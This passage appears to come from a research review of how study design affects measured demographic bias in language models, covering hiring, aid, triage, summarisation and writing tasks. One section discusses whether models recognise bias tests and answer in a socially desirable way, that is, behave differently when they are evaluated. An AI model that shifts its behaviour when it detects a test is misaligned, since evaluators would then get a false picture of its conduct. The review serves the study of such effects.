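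The study was exploratory. Young and Matthews did not register their plans in advance, and they wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of Study 1. They drafted the six original cases with Claude, and no clinician reviewed them. In all 50 other cases, the expert's answer was to offer a low dose of an opioid, so those cases can't be used to test whether a model withholds opioids appropriately. The researchers used only one wording of the instructions for each set of cases and required short, structured answers in English. They saved the brief explanation in each answer but did not analyse it, so the results cover only the ratings and treatment choices.

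## How the form of the test changes the measured bias

Researchers who test similar models for the same bias often reach opposite conclusions. Lukk lists eight such studies, most of them about hiring. Gaebler and colleagues and Tamkin and colleagues found that models favoured women and ethnic minorities, but Salinas and colleagues, Lippens, and Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse. Nghiem and colleagues found both patterns in the same two models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. The models preferred women's names when choosing from a group of candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when considering each candidate alone.

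Differences in how the studies asked their questions can't fully explain why they disagree, though Lukk attributes the disagreement to them. Six of the eight studies showed the model one person at a time, including both that found a preference for women and minorities and all four that found a penalty.

The age of the models may matter too. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models the same yes-or-no question about 24,024 pairs of job applicants who differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, had a rate of yes answers 2.12 percentage points higher for White names than for Black ones. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points even after correction for multiple comparisons. This fits several of the older studies, since Lippens tested only GPT-3.5, as did Armstrong and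 colleagues. But Tamkin and colleagues found that Claude 2.0, also from 2023, favoured minorities, and because Gao and colleagues tested only one old model, they can't tell whether its result reflects its age or something else particular to GPT-3.5.

To find out whether the form of the test matters, researchers have to vary it while keeping the models and the cases the same.

### Rating, ranking and dividing money

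Lukk's FairFund-Bench is a set of 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. He wrote 75 appeals by hand, modelling their length and content on 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. These 75 appeals cover 15 situations, each with five versions that differ in what caused the trouble. In one situation, a tenant has no car to get to work. One version gives no clear cause, and three others blame an accident, neglected engine trouble, or a crash linked to drink-driving. The fifth also describes the drink-driving crash, but adds that the driver has started counselling. Lukk then varied the names to signal four races and two genders, which produced the 600 appeals.

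Fourteen models rated the priority of single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five appeals, and divided $10,000 among the people in each group.

Each group of prompts was either transparent or disguised. In a transparent test of race, the model received four appeals that were identical except for the names. In a disguised test, each name came with a different situation, so no single prompt looked like a bias test. Graeco-Latin squares matched every race with every situation equally often across the whole set.

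The ratings and rankings gave different pictures:

| Compared with White claimants | Rated alone (points) | Ranked in a group (places) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 | No significant difference |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (not significant) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

Only the Asian claimants clearly went from an advantage in ratings to a penalty in rankings. Even for them the evidence is thin, because both 95% confidence intervals come close to zero (+0.005 to +0.09 for ratings and −0.116 to −0.017 for rankings). The penalty is also small, about one place lost in every 15 rankings. Lukk did not treat names as random effects, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat greater.

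### Equal shares in transparent tests

The form of the test most strikingly affected how models divided money. In transparent tests, where the appeals differed only in race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. In disguised tests, it did so in only 2% of groups for race and 28% for gender. Grok 4.20 was the main exception in the transparent tests, splitting the money equally in only about a third of those for race.

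The average gap between racial groups was $36 in transparent tests and $121 in disguised ones. The corresponding gaps between women and men were $25 and $102. An equal share among the four claimants is $2,500, so even the $121 gap is only about 5% of a share.

Lukk concludes, plausibly, that transparent tests understate the bias models show in more realistic conditions, but chance could explain part of the increase. The dollar figures are averages of absolute gaps, and random variation alone pushes both these averages and the Wasserstein distance above zero. A model has no random variation if it always splits the money equally, but plenty if it weighs four different situations. If each claimant's share varied by chance with a standard deviation of $500, after allowing for the situation and its place in the list, an unbiased model would show an average absolute gap of about $60 between two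 races over 120 groups. A comparison using only White names would have shown how much of the $121 was due to chance.

In transparent tests, the stated cause of the trouble made a much larger difference than race or gender. People with an outside cause, such as an accident, received $469 more on average than people who had made an ordinary mistake, who in turn received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as drinking. Seeking help for a stigmatised problem added $795. These amounts are four to seven times the racial gap in disguised tests and 13 to 22 times the gap in transparent tests. Lukk summarises this as roughly a tenfold difference.

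The contrast is smaller when disguised tests are compared with each other. In a subset of disguised tests that varied the cause, the median model gave $165 more to people whose situation had an outside cause than to people who had made a mistake, and $100 more to people who sought help. Those amounts are close to the disguised racial gap of $121, though the comparison is rough because one set of figures uses medians and groups of five, and the other uses averages and groups of four. When the prompt told models to consider who was "most deserving", the $165 rose to $381 and the $100 to $467. The effect of the cause is still much better established than the effect of race, because it went in the same direction in nearly every model and task.

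### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal between rating and ranking also occurs in decisions that regulators watch closely. They took Lukk's 40 names and attached them to job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients, with 12 basic profiles of each kind. Five models rated the cases from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The models answered 40,726 requests, including those from extra experiments.

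The 36 planned contrasts covered three kinds of case, three tasks and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). None remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

This is weaker evidence against a reversal than it sounds. In the main test, which they had fixed in advance, the researchers checked whether Black job applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The estimated difference was +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17, which includes a reversal of the size Lukk reported. He had also found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the researchers were looking for a reversal in a group where he had found only an advantage in ratings.

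That advantage may be real in hiring and lending. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending, each about half of Lukk's 0.09. Both intervals exclude zero before the correction. In triage the difference was only 0.003 points.

In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk had reported, but they could not do so in lending or triage. Even the hiring result depends on 600 groups of applicants that they added to the original 150 after seeing their first results. It also compares Black applicants with White applicants, whereas Lukk's penalty was for Asian claimants.

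### Planted disparities

A null result is more convincing if the same analysis can find a bias that is known to be there. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting disparities of known size in the triage rankings and estimating them as if they were real:

| Planted (standard deviations) | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
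| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values closely, but the analysis could distinguish only the two larger disparities from zero. Lukk's penalty of 0.067 places is about 0.06 standard deviations in a ranking of four, so the triage analysis could miss an effect of that size. The study also did not measure whether the models connected the names with race, and recovering a planted disparity doesn't show that they did.

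### A wording effect that came from the applications

In another experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for rating job applicants. With one new wording, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants, a much larger gap than any other racial difference in the study.

The apparent effect of the wording came from how the researchers assigned names to applications. They used a rotating schedule whose length shared a common factor with the number of applications, so each application received only some of the names, and Black names happened to be paired with weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications with Black names averaged 2.96 points and those with White names 3.39. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording fell to −0.01. They then repeated the experiment with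 a balanced schedule and measured an effect of +0.01.

This imbalance produced a false gender gap in the performance reviews, where the women received more of the unfavorable facts. Changing only the name within each prompt does not prevent it if researchers then compare averages over different sets of prompts. A simple safeguard is to calculate the average quality of the cases behind each group's results, both overall and in every subset.

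The order of the applicants had a more lasting effect. Being first in the list improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. Vohra and Ravikiran call position the largest effect they measured, but the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. Each race appeared equally often in each position, so the advantage of being first could not distort the average racial gaps. It would still matter to an employer who always lists applicants in the order they applied.

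### Where the two studies differ

Both studies used the same names, a rating scale from 1 to 5 and balanced disguised tests, but other parts of their designs differed:

| | Lukk | Vohra and Ravikiran |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Appeals for aid | Job, credit and emergency cases |
| Models | 14 | 5 others |
| Ties in rankings | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Cases in a disguised ranking | Different situations, same type of cause | Applications of four quality levels |
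| Black advantage in ratings | 0.09 points | 0.003 to 0.047 points |
| Ranking penalty | 0.067 places for Asian claimants | None detected |

Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that forcing models to rank people in a strict order may have caused part of the reversal. If four appeals are identical, a model that can't declare a tie has to pick an arbitrary order. Some of the models in Lukk's study gave tied ranks despite the ban, in 6.8% of the transparent tests of race. However, the penalty for Asian claimants was larger in disguised tests (0.075 places) than in transparent ones (0.050), and models almost never gave tied ranks to disguised appeals. The ban on ties therefore seems unlikely to explain most of the reversal.

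Differences in quality between the cases may matter more. In the disguised hiring tests, the applications ranged from weak to strong, so their merits could determine most of the ranking. Lukk's disguised appeals shared the same type of cause and were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a name could more easily affect the result, as in Chu and Hou's experiment with skincare brands.

Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's appeals on their own five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower than White ones, almost exactly the original figure, and Black claimants scored 0.193 points higher. These results suggest that the appeals, rather than the choice of models, account for some of the disagreement, but they do not confirm the reversal because both intervals include zero.

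### Judging people alone or against each other

Other studies confirm that asking a model to compare people can change a result, though not always by reversing it. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) converted existing bias tests into two forms and ran both on 19 open models. One form asks about a single person, as in "Should the school hire Mary?" The other asks the model to choose between Mary and James.

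In one of the tests, models decide who should receive some advantage. Llama 3.1 70B treated women and men almost equally when it considered people one at a time, but it picked the woman about 89% of the time when it had to choose between a woman and a man. The other nine models in the main analysis also favoured women in direct comparisons, with preferences ranging from barely measurable to strong.

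A forced choice can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. If a model scores Mary 4.02 and James 4.00, it may answer yes for both when it evaluates them separately, yet pick Mary every time it must choose between them. Marcuzzi and colleagues found no significant difference between the two forms of the test when the prompt contained enough information to determine the right answer. The 89% is therefore a good guide to how the model breaks ties, but not to how it would treat applicants with clearly different qualifications.

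When the test added the option "Prefer not to answer", Llama declined to choose 92% of the time. Among its remaining answers, it chose women more often than men, by 33 percentage points, but over all its answers the difference was only about 3 points. Frequent refusals can hide a preference, as Marcuzzi and colleagues warn, but a user who accepts the refusals will rarely encounter that preference.

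*Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found the same main result with two forms of test. The researchers gave 18 models résumés from Singapore without names, in which languages, hobbies and volunteering hinted at ethnicity and gender. Résumés with Chinese or Caucasian associations generally did better than those with Malay or Indian ones, whether the models scored each résumé alone or compared it with a version without those details.

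The gender results were less stable. When models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. In direct comparisons, men ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower among Malay and Indian ones. A robotics club may suggest a useful skill as well as a gender, so these gaps may not reflect gender alone. The study is still a clear counterexample to the claim that comparison generally reverses ethnic bias.

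### Prompts that resemble gender tests

The wording of a prompt can reveal its purpose, just as identical cases can. Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied this in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, using short descriptions such as "There is a person with a moustache." They measured how likely six open models were to continue with "he", "she" or "they". Some prompts contained an instruction, such as "Complete the following description", and some mentioned gender, with phrases such as "while inferring the described person's gender".

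They calculated the shift between two prompts as

shift = ½ × (|change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"|)

Suppose the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" go from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the probability has moved from "he" to "they". Most models had an average shift of about 0.5. Mentioning gender generally had a larger effect than adding an instruction, and the models tended to move from "he" towards "they".

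Gao and Kreiss also altered two published bias tests. In one, putting "Gender Bias Test:" before each question reduced the bias score of one version of Google's Flan-T5 from 0.85 to 0.24. For another version, it changed the score from 0.42 to −0.10, reversing the direction of the bias. These models are old, but the experiment isolates the effect of the added words because the rest of each question stayed the same.

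The pronoun experiment is harder to interpret, because mentioning gender often changed the task. Asking for "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind" is different from asking for "the word". In the multiple-choice prompts, "she" was an option only when the prompt didn't mention gender, and "they" only when it did. These changes may explain part of the move towards "they".

Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models knew they were taking a test. A model may have learned during training that text about gender bias tends to contain neutral pronouns, and may reproduce that pattern without representing the purpose of the prompt.

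### Whether models recognise the test

Lukk suggests that models may split money equally because they detect a bias test and give the socially desirable answer. His other two explanations are that the prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, and that the models may be right to treat people equally when nothing relevant distinguishes them.

Vohra and Ravikiran tried to separate these explanations with four kinds of ranking. Afterwards, they showed each model the request it had received, in a new conversation, and asked what the request was for. One version of the question offered five purposes to choose from, including "a test of fairness or demographic bias". The other let the model answer in its own words, and a keyword rule classified the answer.

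| Four applicants in one prompt | All tied | Called a fairness test, from a list | Called a fairness test, in own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, different races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, different hobbies or neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, different races | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, same race | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The measured recognition rate depends heavily on how researchers ask. For disguised tests of race, it was 70% when models chose from a list and 2% when they answered freely. The list is clearly misleading here, since models also chose "fairness" for 74% of the groups in which everyone had the same race and gender, apparently because the option was offered. The open question may underestimate recognition, because a model can suspect a bias test without mentioning it, and no one checked the keyword rule against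 human judgement.

The hobby results show that models also treat applicants equally when they differ in something other than race or gender. The rule "same application, same rank" would produce every tie in the table, even if the model didn't recognise a test. But the models also identified the hobby prompts as fairness tests, so the experiment can't show whether they tied the applicants because the applications matched or because they recognised a test. Lukk's results have the same ambiguity. Models gave unequal shares to people with different causes of need even in transparent tests, but a fair-minded person might consider the cause of need relevant.

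Studies of other kinds of test also disagree about whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that open models' stated awareness of a test had little causal effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety test.

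Researchers could test the claim more directly by announcing the test and changing nothing else, as Gao and Kreiss did with the words "Gender Bias Test:". For example, researchers could put a similar announcement before half of the prompts in a disguised test of racial bias. If the racial gap shrank, they would know that announcing a test reduces the measured bias. They would still have to find out how often models treat a prompt as a test without an announcement.

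## Whether synthetic results hold for natural text and realistic tasks

An employer who wants to rely on a bias study of invented performance reviews needs to know whether the gap between women and men would be the same if real managers had written the facts, and whether it would be the same if the model wrote reference letters or promotion decisions instead of reviews. Researchers have found fairly close agreement between invented and natural text in simple labelling tasks, but agreement between one task and another is much less reliable.

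### How an audit scored 1.9 billion answers

The largest comparison of invented and natural text is in a 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, who put real names into sentences whose wording determines the answer. They used 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. Each kind of entity had four tasks, such as judging whether a country's action was credible or how risky a company was, with about 1,000 sentences per task. Sixteen open models labelled every pairing of a name and a sentence in English, Russian and Chinese, under four versions of the instructions. That makes 16 × 3 × 4 = 192 answers per pairing, and 1.9 billion in all.

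The researchers turned these answers into one bias score per entity:

1. Give each label a weight, with higher weights for better outcomes, then multiply each weight by the probability of its label and add up the results. In the credibility task, "credible" has a weight of 2 and "not credible" a weight of 1. If the model gives "credible" a probability of 0.06, the sentence scores 2 × 0.06 + 1 × 0.94 = 1.06.
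2. For each sentence, subtract the average score of all the entities and divide by their standard deviation. This shows how far each entity stands above or below the others.
3. Average the results over all the sentences in a task. For an overall score, average over the tasks as well.

The table shows an example with three countries and two sentences, using invented numbers. In sentence A, a country's funding claims collapse, so every score is close to 1. Sentence B is less clear-cut.

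| | Sentence A | Standardised | Sentence B | Standardised | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.06 | +1.22 | 1.60 | 0 | +0.61 |
| Peru | 1.04 | 0 | 1.80 | +1.22 | +0.61 |
| Algeria | 1.02 | −1.22 | 1.40 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

Sweden and Peru tie, although Peru's lead over Sweden in sentence B is ten times Sweden's lead over Peru in sentence A. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two leads equal. A model whose answers barely change with the name can therefore get the same bias scores as one whose answers change a lot. The score mainly measures how consistently a name scores above the others.

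### What the audit found

Western countries averaged +0.277 and Global South countries averaged −0.053. Sweden had the highest score of any country (+0.62) and North Korea the lowest (−1.26). Left and centre politicians averaged +0.040, right and far-right politicians averaged −0.052, and women scored higher than men. Western companies scored slightly higher than Global South companies. These differences had the same direction in all three languages and with all four versions of the instructions.

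The overall scores hide large differences between tasks. Israel averaged +0.149 in three of the tasks but −0.427 when models judged the seriousness of breaches of international law. Financial companies scored +0.103 for the quality of their products and −0.139 for regulatory violations.

Elbouanani and colleagues also conclude that bias is stronger in larger models (averaging 0.105, against 0.076 in smaller ones) and in English (0.203, against less than 0.09 in Russian and Chinese). Because of the standardisation, these figures may only mean that larger models, and models working in English, rank the names more consistently. They conclude that training a model to follow instructions reduces bias. But they report the same figures (0.432 without this training and 0.346 with it) for both the size of the bias and variation between languages, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

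Accuracy gives a better idea of how much the names matter. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. North Korea's score was 0.10 below the average for countries, and 0.16 below it in the credibility task. Most entities scored close to the average.

### Invented sentences compared with natural ones

To check their invented sentences against natural text, Elbouanani and colleagues took sentences from four existing collections and replaced the name in each with a slot. They generated a matching set of invented sentences for each collection, calculated every entity's bias score from both sets, and correlated the scores. The table gives the average and range of these correlations across seven models and three languages.

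| Natural text | Entities | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | Politicians | 0.88 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| News reports | Political parties | 0.89 | 0.73 to 0.98 |
| Tweets | Politicians | 0.88 | 0.59 to 0.95 |
| Financial news | Companies | 0.84 | 0.73 to 0.95 |
| Fact-checked statements | News sources | 0.80 | 0.57 to 0.97 |

These high correlations make it unlikely that the main patterns come from some oddity of the invented sentences. But they measure only whether the same entities rank higher in both kinds of text, so the bias could still be much larger in one than in the other.

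The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewrite many of the natural sentences because they contained details, such as a gender, a place or a specific policy, that would clash with some of the names. GPT-5.1 had also written the invented sentences, so the rewriting may have made the two sets more alike. A separate correlation for the natural sentences that were not rewritten would show whether the rewriting affected the result.

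None of the four collections covers countries, where the audit found its widest gap between groups. Only two of the audit's 12 tasks have a direct counterpart in natural text: judging sentiment towards politicians and towards companies.

For performance reviews, the most serious limitation is that the models only chose a label for a single sentence and did no writing. Elbouanani and colleagues warn against extending the results to free writing. The names were also real, so the comparison can't show whether results for invented people carry over. All the models were open and released between December 2023 and April 2025.

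### A standard bias test and three writing tasks

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, asked whether a standard bias test predicts what models do in tasks that people actually use them for. The test gives a model an unfinished phrase such as "nurse is" and adds up the probabilities of male next words, such as "he", and of female ones, such as "she". It covered 40 occupations, 20 with mostly female workers and 20 with mostly male ones. For the same occupations, the researchers then asked models to write:

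- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be, for example, a nurse
- a user persona, which is a short profile of an imaginary customer that designers use when they plan a product
- a simple paragraph about a nurse for someone learning English

No prompt stated a gender. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation for each task, and the researchers counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. They summarised the results with three metrics:

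neutrality = average over occupations of |male share − female share|

skew = average over occupations of (male share − female share)

stereotype = average over occupations of (share that fits the stereotype − share that goes against it)

If a model describes 90% of nurses and 70% of mechanics as women, the shares of women and men differ by 0.8 for nurses and 0.4 for mechanics. Neutrality is the average difference, (0.8 + 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.6, where 0 is perfect balance. Skew is −0.6, because women outnumber men in both jobs. The stereotype metric is only (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.2, because the output matches the stereotype for nurses and reverses it for mechanics.

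The researchers ranked the models from least to most biased on the standard test and on each writing task, then correlated the rankings:

| Correlation with the standard test | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. Using the standard test to pick the least biased of three Llama 2 models would have given the right answer in three of the nine comparisons, the rate expected from picking at random. Results on one writing task hardly predicted results on another either. Averaged over the metrics, the correlations were 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises.

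Lum and colleagues conclude that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard tests as a guide to bias in real use. That is fair, but their data don't show that test results and bias in real use are unrelated. Each correlation in the table comes from only seven models, because the researchers could not get next-word probabilities for the other two, GPT-4 and Mixtral. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and an observed correlation of 0.57 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9. The seven models also belong to just two families, Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM.

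A further check compared results across the 40 occupations instead of the seven models. Within the Llama 2 models, an occupation's result on the standard test poorly predicted its result in the writing tasks, even when the researchers averaged over ten wordings of each prompt. This evidence is more convincing than the ranking of models, although it covers only one model family.

All the models are now very old. Flan-PaLM dates from 2022, Llama 2 and Mixtral from 2023, and the version of GPT-4 from January 2024. The study also measured which gender a model chooses when nobody has specified one, whereas controlled generation studies specify the gender. The bias those studies measure might be more or less consistent across tasks.

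### Later studies of other tasks and newer models

Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025), in *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, followed up this work with models that respond to spoken questions. They trained three such models to pick a particular kind of answer on one multiple-choice bias test, then tested whether this behavior carried over to other tasks. The trained models did this almost perfectly on the same test. On a different multiple-choice test, training raised one model's share of anti-stereotypical answers from 50% to 59% for male voices but left it almost unchanged, at 41%, for female voices. In longer answers, such as career advice and bedtime stories, only some of the intended changes appeared.

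This is good evidence that teaching a model to pass a multiple-choice test may not make its writing less biased. It's weaker evidence about whether the test scores of ordinary models predict how biased their writing is, since a model that learns to pick certain answers may learn little else. The long-form tasks also used only 20 synthetic voices, with one sample per voice and task.

Newer models show more agreement between tasks when the tasks are similar. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same 200 stereotypes in four formats borrowed from well-known bias tests. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, the less biased model in one format was the more biased one in another. Random rankings would have produced at least one such reversal in about 24 or 25 pairs, so a model's rank in one format was a useful, if imperfect, guide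 to its rank in the others, although Gan and colleagues stress the reversals. All four formats required a short choice about the same statements, so they had far more in common than an unfinished phrase and a bedtime story.

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models for nationality bias using a multiple-choice test, a judging model, and a sentiment comparison of responses to prompts that differed only in the nationality. The sentiment comparison is a simple controlled generation study. Llama 3.1 8B came last on the multiple-choice test, second with the judging model and third on sentiment. It often responded that a question couldn't be answered, which was sometimes marked wrong on the multiple-choice test but tended to score well with the other methods. Methods can therefore disagree because they have different criteria for a good answer,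 as well as because the model behaves differently.

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest differences between tasks. It tested seven models on seven tasks about the same groups. When GPT-5.4-mini was asked to choose between people from two groups for a role or resource, it refused 22.9% of the requests, and every answer it gave fitted the stereotype. When it was asked to complete sentences, it refused 1.6% of the requests and followed the stereotype in 57.4% of its answers, where 50% would mean no preference.

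The researchers argue that safety training suppresses bias in obvious tests but not in subtle ones. These figures fit that explanation poorly, because the answers were more stereotypical in the more obvious test. Text-matching rules scored the choices and a judging model scored the completed sentences, so the scoring may explain part of the difference. The researchers all work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and has a commercial interest in showing that standard tests are inadequate.

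### Templates written by a language model

Realistic text takes a long time to write. Lukk wrote his 75 appeals for aid by hand, whereas Elbouanani and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write more than 12,000 sentences. For each sentence, they picked five random keywords, such as "audit" or "hastily", and asked the model for a sentence that used them, suited any entity and implied a given label without naming it. The random keywords made the sentences more varied than a single instruction would have, but the other models the researchers tried still often produced repetitive sentences.

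A model can also write whole questions. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) presents a system that generates realistic, open-ended questions likely to bring out bias. It argues that multiple-choice tests lack variety and that their fixed answers cannot capture how people talk to chatbots.

A model that writes a test may share habits with the model being tested, which could bias the results. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) warns that a generated test set may favour the model that wrote it. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Silencer*, using tests of mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven models in the study. This ratio was on average 0.103 higher on maths tests that the model had written itself than on human-written ones, and 0.058 higher on language understanding tests.

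Most of that advantage came from wrong answer keys, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes. Topic choice and writing style contributed much less. Neither a performance review nor the audit's bias score uses an answer key, so the largest source of the problem is absent. GPT-5.1 was also not among the models in the audit. Topics and style could still matter if, for instance, a model writes only about the kinds of workplace mistakes that it treats the same way for women and men.

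Model-written cases may also be too easy. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to produce new versions of two demanding reading tests, one about negation and one about quantities. They revised their instructions repeatedly and filtered the results. In the final samples, 73% of the negation questions and 89% of the quantity questions followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language researchers compared the generated material with the human-written originals and often preferred the generated version.

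However, the models usually scored higher on the generated questions. On the negation test, GPT-4o answered 69.8% of the human-written questions correctly and 84.1% of the generated ones, which moved it from last to first among five models. Llama 3.3, which had been first, scored about the same on both versions and fell to third. Gill and colleagues suggest that the generated questions may follow regular patterns or lack the creativity of human writers. They used only a few hundred questions, so chance may explain some of the changes in rank.

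They studied reading comprehension, not bias, and did not compare how varied the two versions were. But their result suggests a risk for bias studies. If a model writes facts that make every employee plainly good or plainly bad, the name will have little effect on the review, as with Guey and colleagues' clear-cut emergency calls. The study may then find less bias than it would with real managers' notes.

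### Checking a synthetic result

Researchers can check the results they get with invented facts against a sample of natural text. For the performance reviews, they could collect notes from real managers, remove the details that identify employees, and insert the names from the study. They should make as few other changes as possible and record them. They should then compare the size of the gap in each kind of text, not just calculate a correlation.

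The natural sample must be large enough to show whether the gap differs between synthetic and natural text. Suppose women's reviews score 0.05 lower than men's with invented facts (standard error 0.015) and 0.01 lower with managers' notes (standard error 0.04). If the two estimates are independent, their difference is 0.04 with a standard error of √(0.015² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.043, so the study can't establish whether the gaps differ, even though one estimate is five times the other.

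If a model wrote the templates, a few people who know the work should write some too, without seeing the model's versions. The researchers can then add the author, human or model, as another factor in the balanced design. An interaction between gender and author would show that the gap depends on who wrote the facts. Using several models as writers and leaving out the model being tested also helps. Yuan and colleagues combined the work of several models, had them paraphrase each other's questions and correct each other's answer keys, and gave less weight to the less reliable writers. Together these steps raised the average correlation with human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

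Covering several tasks need not take more requests. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 requests per model. The bias score differed from the average over all 360 templates by 10.6 percentage points when they used a single template, and by 1.9 points when they spread the requests at random over all 360. The broad sample had an advantage because the target was an average over the same templates, and the comparison doesn't show that either approach would predict the result in a new task.

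Researchers should therefore include the tasks people will use the model for, and report the gap for each one separately. Lum and colleagues likewise advise English teachers not to choose a model based only on the study's English exercises, and to test it on the material they plan to create.

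## From a measured difference to harm to people

Suppose a study shows that a model writes cooler performance reviews of women than of men. It doesn't follow that any woman will lose a promotion. That conclusion needs five further premises:

1. The prompts that managers write resemble the ones in the study.
2. The product that managers use behaves like the tested model.
3. The difference is large enough to change a decision.
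4. The people who read the reviews act on them.
5. No later step, such as an interview or an appeal, corrects the result.

An allocational harm, such as a lost promotion, depends on all five. A representational harm depends on fewer, because a demeaning review may do harm as soon as someone reads it.

### Summaries of real care records

When social workers in England assess someone for long-term care, they write a short description of the person's needs. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, took these descriptions for 617 older people from a London council's records, with their identities disguised. He had Meta's Llama 3 write a copy of each with the gender swapped, and used software to reject pairs that differed in length, not counting gendered words. He also left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, where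 a swap would make no sense.

Two models from 2024, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, and two from 2019, BART and T5, then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. This gave 617 × 2 × 6 × 4 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs.

Rickman scored the summaries with the regard classifier and with SiEBERT, a sentiment classifier trained on reviews and social media posts. He rejected a third scorer because it scored the original and swapped notes differently before any model had summarised them. He then fitted a mixed model with terms for the maximum length, the summarising model, gender, and the interaction between summarising model and gender, plus random effects for the 617 records. He also counted words from lists about physical health, mental health and other themes.

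| Model | Regard, women minus men | SiEBERT, women minus men | Physical health words (women / men) | Mental health words (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +0.007 | +0.042 | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | −0.002 | −0.006 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 |
| BART | −0.004 | +0.009 | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 |
| T5 | −0.005 | −0.010 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 |

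All four of Gemma's differences were statistically significant, and none of Llama 3's were. The word-count tests are the weaker evidence because they treat every word as independent, even though all the words came from the same 617 records.

People get social care according to need, and a cheerful summary can hide need. Gemma's summaries were more favourable for women than for men, so someone who measured only sentiment might conclude that the model favoured women. Its summary of one record described an 84-year-old man with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". Its summary of the version about a woman described her as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Gemma used "unable" 373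 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women.

Rickman also searched the summaries from all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a summary mentioned a condition missing from the original. The gender difference in Gemma's summaries therefore came mostly from leaving out women's conditions, not from inventing conditions for men.

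These results support the premise about realistic prompts better than most, since social workers wrote the notes. About 400 notes written by language models gave a similar pattern, which adds to the evidence that results from synthetic and natural text often agree. But Rickman's graphics card could handle only short texts, so each record had between 200 and 500 words, whereas a real care file can cover decades. He also measured only the summaries and did not observe any care decisions.

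### Real requests to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a large sample of what people type into a chatbot, which outside researchers lack. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, its researchers took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT subscribers had written up to January 2024 and sorted them into 66 tasks, one of which was writing a performance review. They replayed the opening message of each chat, changing the user's name but not the names of people the user asked about.

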